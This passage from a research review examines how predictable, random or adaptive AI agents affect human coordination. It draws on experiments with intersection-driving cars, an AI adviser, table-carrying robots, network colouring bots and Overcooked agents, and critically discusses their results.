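where π is the probability, according to the network, that a person with goal *g* would take action *aᵢ* in state *sᵢ*. A move that people often make on the way to the star and rarely on the way to the triangle shifts the belief towards the star.

The model predicted people's inferences only slightly better than chance. In a simpler grid with two possible goals, 200 people watched recorded moves and guessed where the agent was going. The model predicted 57.6% of their guesses correctly, while a version that assumed shortest paths predicted 49.8%. People guessed the true goal 59.4% of the time, so always predicting the true goal would have been more accurate than using the model. The model was also overconfident. Its cross-entropy, an error measure that penalises misplaced confidence, was 0.75, while giving each goal a 50% chance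 would have produced a lower error of about 0.69, assuming natural logarithms.

The model was more useful for designing actions that people could interpret. Yu and colleagues trained agents with a bonus that grew with the probability the model assigned to the agent's true goal. They call these policies explicable, but the bonus rewards legibility, which is how well an observer can identify the goal. In a test with 300 people, participants identified the goals of ordinary agents 55% to 60% of the time. They did better with agents trained for legibility, and best when the training used the model based on human moves. For this kind of training, the model only has to identify moves that make the goal clear, not predict how people will interpret ambiguous ones.

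Yu and colleagues then tested whether an agent that took people's beliefs into account would be a better partner. They assigned each of 400 people to one of five agents for 30 games. One agent had trained by self-play, two with varied groups of simulated partners, and one with an imitation of human players. The fifth had trained with a simulated person who also inferred the agent's goal and responded to it. Teams with this belief-based agent earned significantly more than the other teams, and the agent came first of three in a second game with 300 people.

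In one layout, the belief-based agent immediately moved up towards its star, and 10 of its 12 human partners went to their own star. The self-play agent moved down, which did not make its goal clear, and only 5 of its 13 partners chose the same shape. In another layout, most of the agents waited for the person to show a preference, and the belief-based agent had no clear advantage over self-play.

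The advantage also depends on whether the partner tries to infer the agent's goal. With a simulated partner who did, the belief-based agent scored 0.77 and the next best agent scored 0.66. With a simulated partner who ignored the agent, the belief-based agent scored 0.58, while the agent trained with an imitation of people scored 0.63. Yu and colleagues also assume that people always infer goals in the same way, although this may change as they get used to an agent.

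### Displaying a forecast instead

Designers can also leave the policy unchanged and show the person what the agent is about to do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, did this in *Overcooked*. They recorded an agent's games with copies of itself and with other agents of varying skill, and trained a separate network on these records. The network needs no access to the agent's internal workings. It predicts the agent's next three actions from the last ten steps of a game, and the predictions appear on the screen as a trail of arrows and icons.

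The researchers divided 87 participants into three groups. One saw the trained forecasts, one saw random forecasts without being told they were random, and one saw none. Each person played ten 80-second games. In each of five kitchens, they played one game with a self-play agent and one with an agent trained with varied partners.

The trained forecasts significantly raised the team's reward in four of the kitchens, compared with no forecast, and they helped with both agents. The forecasts made no difference in the fifth kitchen, where one player could fill the pots and the other serve the soup, so the players rarely got in each other's way. Random forecasts brought no improvement, so having arrows on the screen does not explain the gain. In the four kitchens where the trained forecasts helped, people who saw them also reported being better able to predict their partner's intentions than the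 other groups did. Wang and colleagues did not check these reports by asking people to predict the agent's moves.

The forecasts were useful even though they were often wrong. In games with people, the network correctly predicted 60% to 82% of the self-play agent's actions, depending on the kitchen, and 77% to 87% of the other agent's. In seven of the ten combinations of agent and kitchen, it was less accurate with people than with artificial partners, probably because people play in more varied ways.

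No experiment described here compares a display with a predictable policy in the same task. The *Overcooked* results suggest that a display can be enough when the agent has several reasonable options, its next few actions are fairly easy to predict from the situation, and the person can watch the screen while working. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent can reach the serving counter by two routes, and the arrows show the person which route to keep clear.

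A display can't make the policy less random, and a predictor outside the agent can't predict a random choice any better than a person who knows the probabilities. A display connected to the agent could show the action the agent has already sampled, but this would give little warning if the agent samples a new action at every step.

Three actions in this version of *Overcooked* also last only 0.6 seconds. That can be enough time to step aside, but a person deciding which job to take on needs to know the agent's goal. Words may be more useful for conveying that goal. In a user study that Persiani and Hellström describe, people guessed a robot's goal sooner when it announced the most informative parts of its plan first than when it described the plan from beginning to end or in reverse. The most informative parts were usually the actions that directly achieved the goal.

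People also need to know how an agent would respond to choices they have not yet made. Before leaving an onion on the counter, a cook may want to know whether the agent would pick it up. The arrows can't show this until the onion is there, but a cook who has learned the agent's policy can predict it. A wrong forecast may also be worse than none if people rely on it, and Wang and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with the predictor to mislead users. A pedestrian in front of a driverless car may have no display and can only judge from how the car moves.

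## Experiments on repeated encounters with fixed and adaptive agents

People who meet the same agent repeatedly can learn its policy from what it does. Most of the agents in the following experiments used policies that researchers wrote by hand or computed from a hand-written model of the person, rather than policies the agents had learned themselves. This let the researchers control how random or adaptive the agents were. The one exception is a robot that learned people's preferences from their demonstrations. A policy learned through reinforcement learning may be harder for people to learn, because nobody has designed it to follow a simple rule.

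### Drivers and a car that sometimes stops

Karabag and colleagues tested their car game with 24 people aged 19 to 31 in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant drove a car in place of the game's pedestrian. They approached a T-intersection on the road that ends there and had to turn left while an autonomous car approached on the through road. Both roads had yield signs. If the autonomous car decided not to stop and the participant went ahead anyway, the autonomous car braked hard to avoid a crash.

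Participants played for virtual points, with the same payoffs as in the pedestrian game. Those who did not complete the turn in time earned nothing, and anyone who stopped for a car that then drove on would inevitably run out of time.

Each of the car's six versions had a fixed probability of stopping (0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9), applied independently in each encounter. Each participant met two randomly assigned versions, 15 times each. This gave 720 encounters in total, or about 120 per version. Before every encounter, participants estimated the chance that the car would stop and rated their confidence in the estimate from 1 to 5.

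The table shows the average return per encounter that the payoffs imply for each version. The first column of returns is for a driver who knows the stopping probability. The second, which covers encounters 2 to 15, is for a driver who goes by the share of past encounters in which the car stopped and tosses a coin if that share is exactly half. The last column gives participants' average confidence at the end.

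| Probability that the car stops | Return with an informed driver | Return with a driver who counts | Participants' final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | −7.2 | −7.0 | 4.12 |
| **0.25** | −6.0 | −5.3 | 3.71 |
| **0.4** | −4.8 | −3.0 | 4.14 |
| **0.6** | 0.8 | −0.4 | 3.77 |
| **0.75** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.22 |
| **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.18 | 4.28 |

In describing the experiment, Karabag and colleagues give a return of about 0.5 for stopping just over half the time with an informed driver. But the payoffs imply about 1, which is also the figure they give earlier in the paper.

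With real drivers, the car that stopped 60% of the time did worse than the two that stopped more often, as the counting model predicts. Its average return was below zero, so a car that always stopped would have beaten it. A car that proceeds gains 2 if the other driver stops and loses 8 otherwise, so for the average to be negative, participants must have gone ahead more than one time in five when the 60% car proceeded, even though stopping was the better choice for them too.

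On average, participants' estimates approached the true probability for most versions of the car. They approached it quickly for the cars that stopped 10% and 90% of the time, and varied more for the cars in between. The 10% and 90% cars differ in courtesy but are equally random, so courtesy alone can't explain why participants learned quickly. Most people began at 50% and moved away from it more slowly than the observed stops justified. A driver who expects a stop half the time has no reason to prefer either action, so a small influence can make them go ahead.

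The cars that usually drove on earned more than they would have with informed drivers, and more than they would have if participants had made the best choice based on the stops they had seen. Karabag and colleagues attribute the second difference to a general bias towards stopping, which may simply be how people drive at a yield sign. The car benefits from this bias at the expense of the other driver, who earns nothing after stopping for a car that drives on.

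A study of this size can show that people learn within 15 encounters roughly how often a car stops, but it can't rank the cars reliably. Suppose participants went ahead in a quarter of the encounters in which the 60% car proceeded. Its expected return would be −0.2, but the standard error over 120 independent encounters would be about 0.25. The real uncertainty is larger because encounters with the same person are not independent. The 90% car's expected return can't exceed 0.2, so the difference between the two cars could easily be due to chance. Karabag and colleagues report no significance tests. Participants' experience with their first car may also have affected how they treated the second.

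The comparison of returns is also limited because, among the three cars that stopped more than half the time, the less random cars were also more cautious. The study could have separated these effects by comparing a car that stops at random 75% of the time with one that stops at three of every four encounters in a fixed order. This would also have tested whether people notice a pattern or just count stops.

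### Learning when an adviser is wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) did test whether people could find a pattern, though in a different kind of task. Participants decided whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective, with recommendations from an AI adviser called Marvin. They could accept each recommendation, earning 4 cents if Marvin was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that found the correct answer but earned nothing.

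The researchers specified which objects Marvin would misjudge, such as all small circles, rather than training a model. They also generated the correct answers at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin made mistakes. Each version of the game had 25 workers, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. This exclusion probably makes the task look somewhat easier than it was.

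Workers' decisions improved with practice. Bansal and colleagues follow one worker whose adviser misjudged small circles. She first learned to override it for small red circles, then made a mistake on small blue ones. She learned to override it for those too, but made another mistake on a small red circle before she worked out that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions before about round 45.

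Teams earned less when the errors followed a more complex pattern, such as "red squares and small circles" instead of just "red squares". They also generally earned less when each object had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. For a given number of visible features, they earned more when the pattern specified more of them, because the errors then affected fewer objects.

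The researchers then made the errors less consistent. In two versions, Marvin was wrong about 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and right about all the others, and workers still learned when to rely on it. In a third version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of workers who made the best choice hardly rose above half.

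In every version, workers should press the button for objects that fit the pattern and accept advice about the others. Accepting advice about an object that fits the pattern loses at least 10 cents on average. But in the third version, accepting advice about other objects earns only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never errs outside the pattern. Workers therefore had less to gain from finding the rule, and a single unlucky acceptance lost as much as four correct ones earned. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from these payoffs and how much from the difficulty of seeing the pattern.

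Drivers in the driving study had only one number to learn, while Marvin's errors depended on the situation, as the actions of most useful policies do. Even a consistent rule was hard to learn if it was complicated. Bansal and colleagues add that a consistent rule can look random if the model uses information that the person can't see, as with the robot that turned according to its battery level. They recommend choosing a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to learn, and they warn that an update can introduce errors where users have learned to trust the old version. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few studies have compared different patterns of AI error, so there is little to compare their findings with.

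Advice differs from joint action in what people have to predict. The worker sees Marvin's recommendation before deciding and only needs to judge whether it is right, while the driver at the intersection has to choose before knowing what the car will do. The worker can also do without the adviser and miss out on only 4 cents, but the driver can't avoid dealing with the other car. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people learn a rule from examples, but weaker evidence about how well they would coordinate with an agent that follows it.

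### A robot that gives way

Neither the car nor Marvin responded to the person, but the robot in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, did. In the simulated task, a person and a robot have to rotate a table before carrying it out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces either the door or the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensor can then see the exit, but the person doesn't know this.

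The robot needs to estimate whether the person will follow its lead. Nikolaidis and colleagues assume that people have a bounded memory, meaning that they consider only the last few steps, here three. The model identifies the strategy that each partner used most often in those steps. If the two strategies differ, the person switches to the robot's with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. The researchers call α the person's adaptability. It varies between people, and the robot can't observe it directly.

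The robot starts by treating five values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, as equally likely. After each disagreement that the model covers, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new belief in α ∝ old belief in α × (α if the person switches, 1 − α if they don't).

Ignoring the occasional random actions that the model also allows for, the robot's average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after one refusal and to about 0.17 after two. If the person instead switches at the first opportunity, the estimate rises to 0.75. A planning program calculates in advance what the robot should do for each combination of table position, recent history and belief. The robot first turns the table the better way and gives in if the person seems unlikely to follow.

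The resulting policy is deterministic but depends on history. To predict when the robot will give in, a person would have to know its current estimate of α, which they can't see. Nikolaidis and colleagues also tested a robot that always turns the table the same way, which is much easier to predict, and one that learned through cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles so the person can demonstrate their preferences.

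The researchers recruited people online and kept only those who at first preferred the worse direction. After they also excluded inattentive people, 69 remained, 23 for each robot. Participants pressed buttons to rotate the table. When their choice matched the robot's, they saw a video of the table turning. Otherwise, the table stayed still and they saw a message that they and the robot had disagreed.

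With the adaptive robot, 13 of the 23 participants ended up turning the table the better way. With the cross-trained robot, 6 did, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.036). The fixed robot, which was the most predictable, was also the most successful by this measure. Everyone who worked with it turned the table the better way because they could not finish the task otherwise.

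But participants rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one (*p* = 0.048). Some who didn't want to change their strategy called the fixed robot "stubborn", while others said that the adaptive robot had tried to anticipate their moves. The difference in trust is only just significant, and people were about equally satisfied with both robots. Still, it suggests that being easy to predict isn't enough to make people trust a robot if they can't influence it. Participants also didn't rate the adaptive robot meaningfully worse than the cross-trained one, which had learned to do what they wanted.

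In an earlier pilot with 30 people, the adaptive robot's model assumed that people remembered only one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching strategies at the same time, like two pedestrians who step the same way to let each other pass. When the person went back to their original strategy, the robot treated this as the person following its previous move, and switched again. The two copying agents in the two-door game fail in the same way. Extending the memory to three steps helped because the robot could then detect that the person had gone back to their earlier strategy.

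The main experiment was too short to show whether people could learn to predict the adaptive robot. Participants did the task twice with it and never had to predict its next move. Someone who carried a table with it every day might learn that it gives in after a few refusals, and might then refuse on purpose. The model cannot represent this because it treats α as a fixed trait rather than something that depends on what the person has learned about the robot.

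### A robot that shows what it can't do

People can also change how they act without copying the robot. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person and a robot clearing a table together over several rounds. The robot doesn't have the location of one bin and may knock another off the table when it reaches for the nearest bottle. It also can't lift the farthest bottle, which is full of water. A person who sees the bin fall will probably move the bins out of the way in the next round, but they still won't know to empty the full bottle.

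The model is a common-payoff game whose payoff table has a row for each robot action and a column for each human action. The robot knows the true payoffs, but the person may be wrong about them. In each round the robot acts first, and the person chooses what they think is the best response. The person then learns the true payoffs for that robot action with probability α, and learns nothing about the payoffs for the robot's other actions.

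The robot therefore has to choose between an action that works well with what the person already knows and one that teaches them something. Suppose it can either do a simple job that earns 5 points per round or reach for the nearest bottle. Reaching earns 8 points per round if the person knows to move the bins and nothing if they don't, but each failure has a 50% chance of teaching them. With four rounds left, the robot should do the simple job, which earns 20 points. The alternative is to fail once on purpose, then keep reaching if the person has learned and do the simple job if they haven't, which earns an expected 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 15 = 19.5 points. With five rounds left, failing once on purpose is better, because it earns an expected 0.5 × 32 + 0.5 × 20 = 26 points, compared with 25 for the simple job.

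If the robot can tell after each round whether the person has learned, for instance by asking them, the computing time for this calculation grows only polynomially with the number of actions and rounds. If the robot has to infer this from the person's later choices, each action has three possible states: the person hasn't seen it, may have learned about it, or has certainly learned about it. Ten actions then give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of states.

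In a table-clearing experiment with people, teams performed significantly better when the robot used this model than when it assumed that people would adopt its whole strategy. In Karabag and colleagues' model, a leader that acts less randomly does better early on but gives up some reward in the long run. This robot may instead give up some reward early on so that its partner can respond better later. The person also learns something different here, because the robot acts before they choose, so they need to know what will happen as a result of its action rather than predict the action itself. A person could predict all of the robot's movements and still not know that it will drop the bin.

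### Random bots that help a group

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, found a case where randomness in an agent helps, although all the evidence so far suggests that it makes an agent harder to work with. They recruited 4,000 people to play a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 players. A group succeeded when every player had chosen a different colour from all their neighbours in the network. According to *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, the supplement to the paper, players earned $2 for taking part and a bonus of up to $3 that shrank over time. The game stopped after five minutes if the group had not found a solution.

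Most of the networks also contained three bots that followed a hand-written rule. Each bot chose the colour that caused the fewest conflicts with its neighbours, except that in some versions it chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots were at the centre of the network, at its edge, or in random positions. Central bots that chose at random 10% of the time helped the most, reducing the median solution time by 55.6%.

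A small example shows how noise can break a deadlock. Four players in a line, each choosing red or green, have chosen red, green, green, red. The middle two are in conflict because their colours match. Switching to red would resolve this conflict for the second player but create one with the first, so the second player has no reason to switch. The third player is in the same position. Everyone is doing the best they can given their neighbours' choices, so the group is stuck.

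Now suppose the second player is a bot that switches to red at random. The first player, whose only neighbour is now also red, switches to green. The line becomes green, red, green, red, and the problem is solved. The random move helped only by giving the first player a reason to change. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, found that randomness also helps when all the players are short-sighted artificial agents. Randomness can therefore work without affecting human psychology.

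This doesn't contradict Karabag and colleagues' result, because players in the colouring game don't need to infer the bots' policy. They can see their neighbours' colours, and if a bot changes its colour they can change theirs. A brief conflict only delays them a little, while in the car game the car loses 10 points for a wrong guess before anyone can react. Karabag and colleagues also assume that the follower can find the best response to whatever the leader does. In the colouring game, no player can see the whole network, and the group's problem is finding a solution at all.

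The bots that helped most were also fairly predictable. With 10% noise, a neighbour who expected a bot to choose the least conflicting colour would have been right at least nine times out of ten, provided they could see which colour that was. A bot that tried a different colour on every tenth move would also break the deadlock in the example, and its neighbours could learn to expect the change. Shirado and Christakis compared different amounts of noise and different positions in the network, so we can't tell from their results whether such a fixed schedule would work as well as random moves.

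## Experiments in the cooking game Overcooked

Several experiments in *Overcooked* tested how well people work with agents with learned policies. The experiments were mainly meant to compare training methods, so to learn about predictability from their results, we have to look at what each agent could remember, how it chose its actions and how long people had to get used to it.

### Learning from people or from many agents

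In 2019, Carroll and colleagues compared two agents that had learned only from other agents, one through self-play and one through population-based training, with a third that had learned from a model of people. In population-based training, three agents trained in pairs, and the program periodically replaced the worst with a slightly altered copy of the best. For the third agent, the researchers first trained a network to imitate people's recorded games, then used it as the agent's partner in reinforcement learning. Agents that trained with this network from the start often let it do all the work, so in four of the five kitchens the agent began in self-play and gradually switched to training with the network.

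Each of 60 people played in all five kitchens with only one kind of agent. Teams earned significantly more with the human-model agent than with the self-play agent (*p* = 0.01) or the population-based one (*p* < 0.01). The human-model agent did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two.

The difference was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that people had worked out how to get good results from the more rigid agents. In the smallest kitchen, for example, these agents always took the same route to the serving counter, even if someone was standing in the way. This was a handicap at first, but people learned within a single game to keep clear, which the simulated partner could not do.

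The result also depends on which games the analysis includes. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games in which people did nothing, stopped early or didn't try to cooperate, for instance by deliberately getting in the agent's way. With these games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). The researchers suspect that these people, who knew their partner was an AI, were testing its limits. Such testing is also how someone would learn what an agent does in unusual situations, but a short game played for a score leaves little room for it.

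Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used no human recordings. Their method, fictitious co-play, starts with 32 agents that each learn the game in self-play and can arrive at different conventions. The researchers save each agent three times: at the start of training, when it has no skill; when it earns half its final reward; and at the end. A new agent then learns to earn as much as possible with all 96 partners. Because the partners no longer change, the new agent has to adjust to them.

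The study compared the fictitious co-play agent with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had trained with one another, and an agent trained with a human model, as in Carroll and colleagues' method. A fifth agent had trained only with the finished versions of the 32 partners. Each of 114 people played 20 one-minute games. Teams served significantly more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with any other (*p* < 0.001 for each comparison). In longer games with a model that imitated human players, teams served an average of 10.6 soups with the fictitious co-play agent and 4.7 with the agent trained only with finished partners.

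After every two games, people said which of their last two partners they preferred. They favoured the fictitious co-play agent over all the others, though only narrowly over the human-model agent (*p* = 0.047). They also preferred the human-model agent to the one from the population (*p* = 0.003). The numbers of soups they served with these two did not differ significantly, so this preference was evidently based on something other than the score.

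### Generating more partners

Even 96 partners may cover only some of the ways people play. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore propose GAMMA in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. They train a network on recorded games to summarise a player's style in 16 numbers and to produce the actions of a player with that style. New combinations of these numbers give new partners, including some with styles between the recorded ones. The agent plays with a different partner in each training game. If some human games are available, the researchers can adjust the network to fit them and choose styles close to the human average.

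Eighty people each played one 60-second game with each of nine agents. One kitchen had a long central counter, and the other was a harder version with two kinds of soup, where a wrong ingredient could spoil the dish. The table shows average team scores for agents trained directly with the partners in the first column and for agents trained with partners generated from those partners' games. CoMeDi and MEP are two other methods for creating varied populations.

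| Source of training partners | Counter kitchen, direct | Counter kitchen, generated | Two-soup kitchen, direct | Two-soup kitchen, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious co-play** | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| **CoMeDi** | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| **MEP** | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| **Human games** | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |

A ninth agent, which combined the MEP population with human games, scored highest in both kitchens, with 91 and 93, but in the two-soup kitchen its lead over the agent trained with a simple imitation of people was not significant. That simple agent scored 85 there, compared with 34 for fictitious co-play, so Strouse and colleagues' result does not hold in every kitchen. None of the agents trained with the CoMeDi population learned to use the second ingredient, because no partner in that population did.

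The reported uncertainties look too small. The lowest score in the table, 26.24 before rounding, has a standard error of 0.96. If a soup earns 20 points, as in Carroll and colleagues' version, the standard error for 80 games with this average would be at least 1.04, which is the value if every team served either one soup or two. Some *p*-values are below 10⁻⁶⁰, which is also hard to reconcile with each person playing only one short game with each agent. The larger differences are probably real, but the smaller ones may not be.

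### Agents that infer the partner's strategy

The GAMMA agent has a recurrent memory, so it can pick up cues about its partner during a game, but it receives no explicit estimate of the partner's style. In preliminary tests, an agent that did receive one learned faster but then got worse with further training.

TALENTS, the agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), relies on an estimate of what type of partner it has. A network is trained to summarise styles of play, which are then sorted into a limited number of types. In training, the agent is given its partner's type, which makes it more likely to take some actions and less likely to take others. With a new partner, it has to infer the type. At each step, it compares the partner's action with what each type would have done and gives more weight to the types that best predicted the action.

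People may change strategy halfway through a game, and an agent that has put nearly all its weight on one type of partner would be slow to adjust. Suppose there are two types, and for 20 steps each of the person's actions is twice as likely under the first type as under the second. The odds are then about a million to one in favour of the first type, and it would take another 20 steps of equally strong evidence for the second to bring them back to even. TALENTS shortens this delay with the fixed-share algorithm, which moves a small part of each type's weight to the others after every step. If the agent moves 1% in this example, it favours the second type after six steps of evidence for that type.

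The algorithm comes with a guarantee. Take a game of *T* steps, *N* types and a partner whose behaviour falls into *m* stretches, with the best-fitting type chosen for each stretch in hindsight. With a well-chosen sharing rate, the agent's extra prediction loss compared with that choice is at most of the order of

√( *T* (*m* ln *N* + *m* ln(*T*/*m*)) ).

If *m* stays the same, the extra loss per step shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. This does not contradict Loftin and Oliehoek's impossibility theorem, which also counts rewards the agent missed by not choosing actions that would have led the partner to behave differently. The guarantee is of little use if none of the types resembles the person, and it does not bound how long the person needs to learn to predict the agent. The paper reports that TALENTS outperformed earlier agents with both artificial and human partners in a kitchen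 with two recipes, three cooking stations and a time limit on orders.

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) leave out the types and give the agent a longer memory. They start with 36 simulated partners, some of which have hidden preferences, such as an aversion to picking up dishes. Each partner has a second agent that has learned to play as well as possible with it. CooT, a transformer (the kind of network behind large language models), receives records of five games with a partner and learns to predict what the second agent would do next. The network does not change when CooT plays with a new partner. The record starts empty and then holds up to five of the most recently finished games.

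Wang and colleagues tested CooT with 36 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, where players moving in opposite directions block each other. Each person played eight consecutive games of about 40 seconds with each of four agents (CooT, an imitation agent, MEP and HSP), without knowing which was which. The imitation agent had learned from the same records as CooT but based its actions only on the current situation. MEP and HSP had trained with varied populations.

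| Agent | Average score | Rating for collaboration | Rating for adaptivity | Times chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooT** | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| **MEP** | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| **Imitation agent** | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| **HSP** | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

People clearly preferred CooT, since random choices would have given each agent about nine votes. Its lead in score is less certain, because Wang and colleagues report no significance tests and the margin of ±9.5 on CooT's average is almost as large as its lead over MEP. With artificial partners in the same kitchen, CooT scored 38.3, below MEP's 40.3 and HSP's 41.1. People's ratings were also only loosely related to the scores. The imitation agent scored nearly as high as MEP, but people found it much worse to work with.

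### Memory, randomness and time to learn

The next table sets out what the four studies with detailed results can tell us about the form of the policy.

| Study | What differed between agents | Memory | Choice of action with people | Games with the same agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human model, 2019** | Training partners | None | Not reported | One in each of five kitchens |
| **Fictitious co-play** | Training partners | All agents | Not reported | At most one in each kitchen |
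| **GAMMA** | Training partners | All agents | Not reported | One |
| **CooT** | Training method and memory | All except the imitation agent | CooT samples; not reported for the others | Eight in a row |

People's scores and preferences in the first three studies don't show whether memory helps or hurts, because the agents within each study had the same kind of network. The fictitious co-play agent and the self-play agent differ only in what they had learned to do with their memory. CooT and the imitation agent differ in memory, but also in the size and design of their networks.

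Simulation allows a cleaner comparison, because CooT plays its first game with no record of earlier games. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it scored 29.6 in the first game with new partners and averaged 41.1 over the first ten. The network and the partners' preferences stayed the same throughout, so most of this gain probably came from the record. In a kitchen with a long counter, the two figures were 21.3 and 22.7, which suggests the record hardly helped there.

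Giving CooT a longer record of past games did not always raise its score. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it scored 33.9 with a record of one game, 41.1 with five and 36.0 with seven. Wang and colleagues think the score dropped because the oldest games no longer reflected the partner's current behaviour. But the drop may also be partly chance, since repeated training runs of the same agent in this kitchen typically differed by about 4 points.

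None of the studies compared an agent that sampled its actions with the same agent taking its most likely action, but Carroll and colleagues found in simulation that deterministic players can get stuck. They tested an agent that planned its moves using one model trained to imitate people and then played with another such model. To keep the planning manageable, they made all players deterministic. The two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. When both players follow fixed rules that depend only on the current state, and the kitchen involves no chance, any state that occurs twice will keep recurring. In other experiments, the researchers had the imitation model take a random action whenever it had been stuck in one place for three steps. A little randomness was enough to break the deadlock, as it was with Shirado and Christakis's bots.

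A person is less likely to stay in such a loop, because they can notice it and try something else. For people, it may matter more what the agent randomises over. TALENTS chooses between larger actions rather than single steps. If an agent picks a task at random and then carries it out, a partner who has recognised the task can predict several moves, whereas they would have to guess each move if the agent chose every step at random.

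We also don't know from these experiments whether people learn an agent's conventions with practice. Participants in the fictitious co-play study never played with the same agent twice in the same kitchen, and those in the GAMMA study played with each agent for a minute. A deterministic agent with an unfamiliar convention would do badly in both studies even if people could learn the convention in five minutes. CooT's eight games give people time to learn, but Wang and colleagues report only one average score per agent, so we can't see whether teams improved from game to game. Even if they did, we wouldn't know whether the person or the agent had learned.

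A better experiment could use the same network. People could play eight games with CooT while it kept its record and eight while the record stayed empty. CooT would sample its actions in half of the sessions and choose the most likely ones in the other half. If people also predicted the agent's next actions, the results would show how memory and randomness affect prediction, separately from how they affect the score.

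### What people noticed

The questionnaires for fictitious co-play, GAMMA and CooT covered topics such as preference, coordination and adaptation, but not predictability or trust. Liang and colleagues still name consistency and predictability as a common theme in their participants' comments. Participants described the plain fictitious co-play agent as illogical and inconsistent, and said that the version trained with generated partners acted logically and deliberately.

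Both agents have the same kind of memory, so the form of the policy does not explain the difference. Liang and colleagues suggest that people often put the plain agent in situations it had never encountered in training, and that it then made mistakes that looked erratic. People can anticipate what a competent agent will do, even if they have not learned its policy, by asking what would be sensible.

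In Strouse and colleagues' kitchens with two pots, the fictitious co-play agent chose its favourite pot about 55.5% of the time, while the other agents strongly preferred one pot. If the fictitious co-play agent tends to go to the pot that needs an onion, a person who can see the kitchen can easily anticipate its choice, even though guessing without looking would be little better than chance. The other agents' choices are much easier to guess without looking, but a fixed preference hinders partners who like to use both pots, as people do. Carroll and colleagues' self-play agent sometimes waited at one pot for a soup while its partner filled the other.

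Some participants did value partners with a fixed pattern they could plan around. One player in Strouse and colleagues' study found it most efficient when a partner seemed to choose one job and stick to it, leaving the other job to the player. Another complained of chaotic partners and could not find a way to adapt to them.

The comments about CooT are mixed, with one on each side, so they don't settle whether people find it predictable. One participant called it more predictable than the imitation agent, which they said moved with less pattern. We would expect the opposite from a count of situations, since the imitation agent needs only the current state, while CooT's choices can depend on the last five games. Another participant thought CooT played best at the beginning and became confusing after a few rounds, as the theory would lead us to expect of an agent that keeps changing.

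Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort all 144 comments and checked the results by hand. Nine people mentioned that CooT had adapted, compared with five for HSP, four for MEP and three for the imitation agent. The imitation agent has no memory, so it can't adapt from one game to the next, yet one of the three said that it acted "stupid at first but learns very fast". The person, rather than the agent, had probably learned to create situations that the agent handled well. People's impressions of an agent's adaptivity are therefore weak evidence about how it works. This applies to the ratings too, where CooT was only 0.2 points ahead of MEP for adaptivity but 0.6 ahead for collaboration.

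CooT was the favourite, but 13 of the 36 comments about it were negative, two more than for MEP. Several people complained that it blocked their way.

### Who has to predict whom

An agent that adapts to its partner could make prediction less necessary. Suppose that two cooks can either fill pots or serve soup, and lose time when both choose the same job. After such a clash, the person changes jobs with probability *r* and the agent with probability *q*. They clash again if both change or neither does, which happens with probability

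*rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*).

If the agent changes jobs half the time, the probability of another clash is one half whatever the person does. An agent that has learned *r* can do better. It should keep its job with a person who gives way nine times out of ten, which reduces the chance of another clash to 10%, and change jobs with a person who almost never gives way. The person doesn't need to know anything about the agent in either case.

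But the person has to be predictable. If they give way at random half the time, the probability of another clash is one half for every *q*, so knowing how often they give way doesn't help the agent. The formula is also symmetrical, so a person who has learned *q* can avoid clashes with an agent that doesn't adapt. Only one of the two needs to predict the other. If both try, they can clash again, because each has learned that the other usually keeps its job, and both change jobs.

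The agents described here learned to do all the adjusting themselves. Strouse and colleagues' training partners had stopped learning, and CooT's had fixed preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that their human-model agent could not take advantage of people's ability to learn, because the simulated human it trained with never adapted. An agent trained with such partners might therefore treat a person's attempt to accommodate it as a lasting preference and change its own behaviour in response.

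How quickly a policy adapts also affects its predictability. When Wang and colleagues replaced CooT's simulated partner with one that had different preferences, CooT took one to six games, 3.7 on average, to reach its usual score with the new partner. If a person tried a new plan in every game, CooT would keep responding to their old plans. TALENTS can revise its estimate within a game, but its partner then has to expect its behavior to change at any time.

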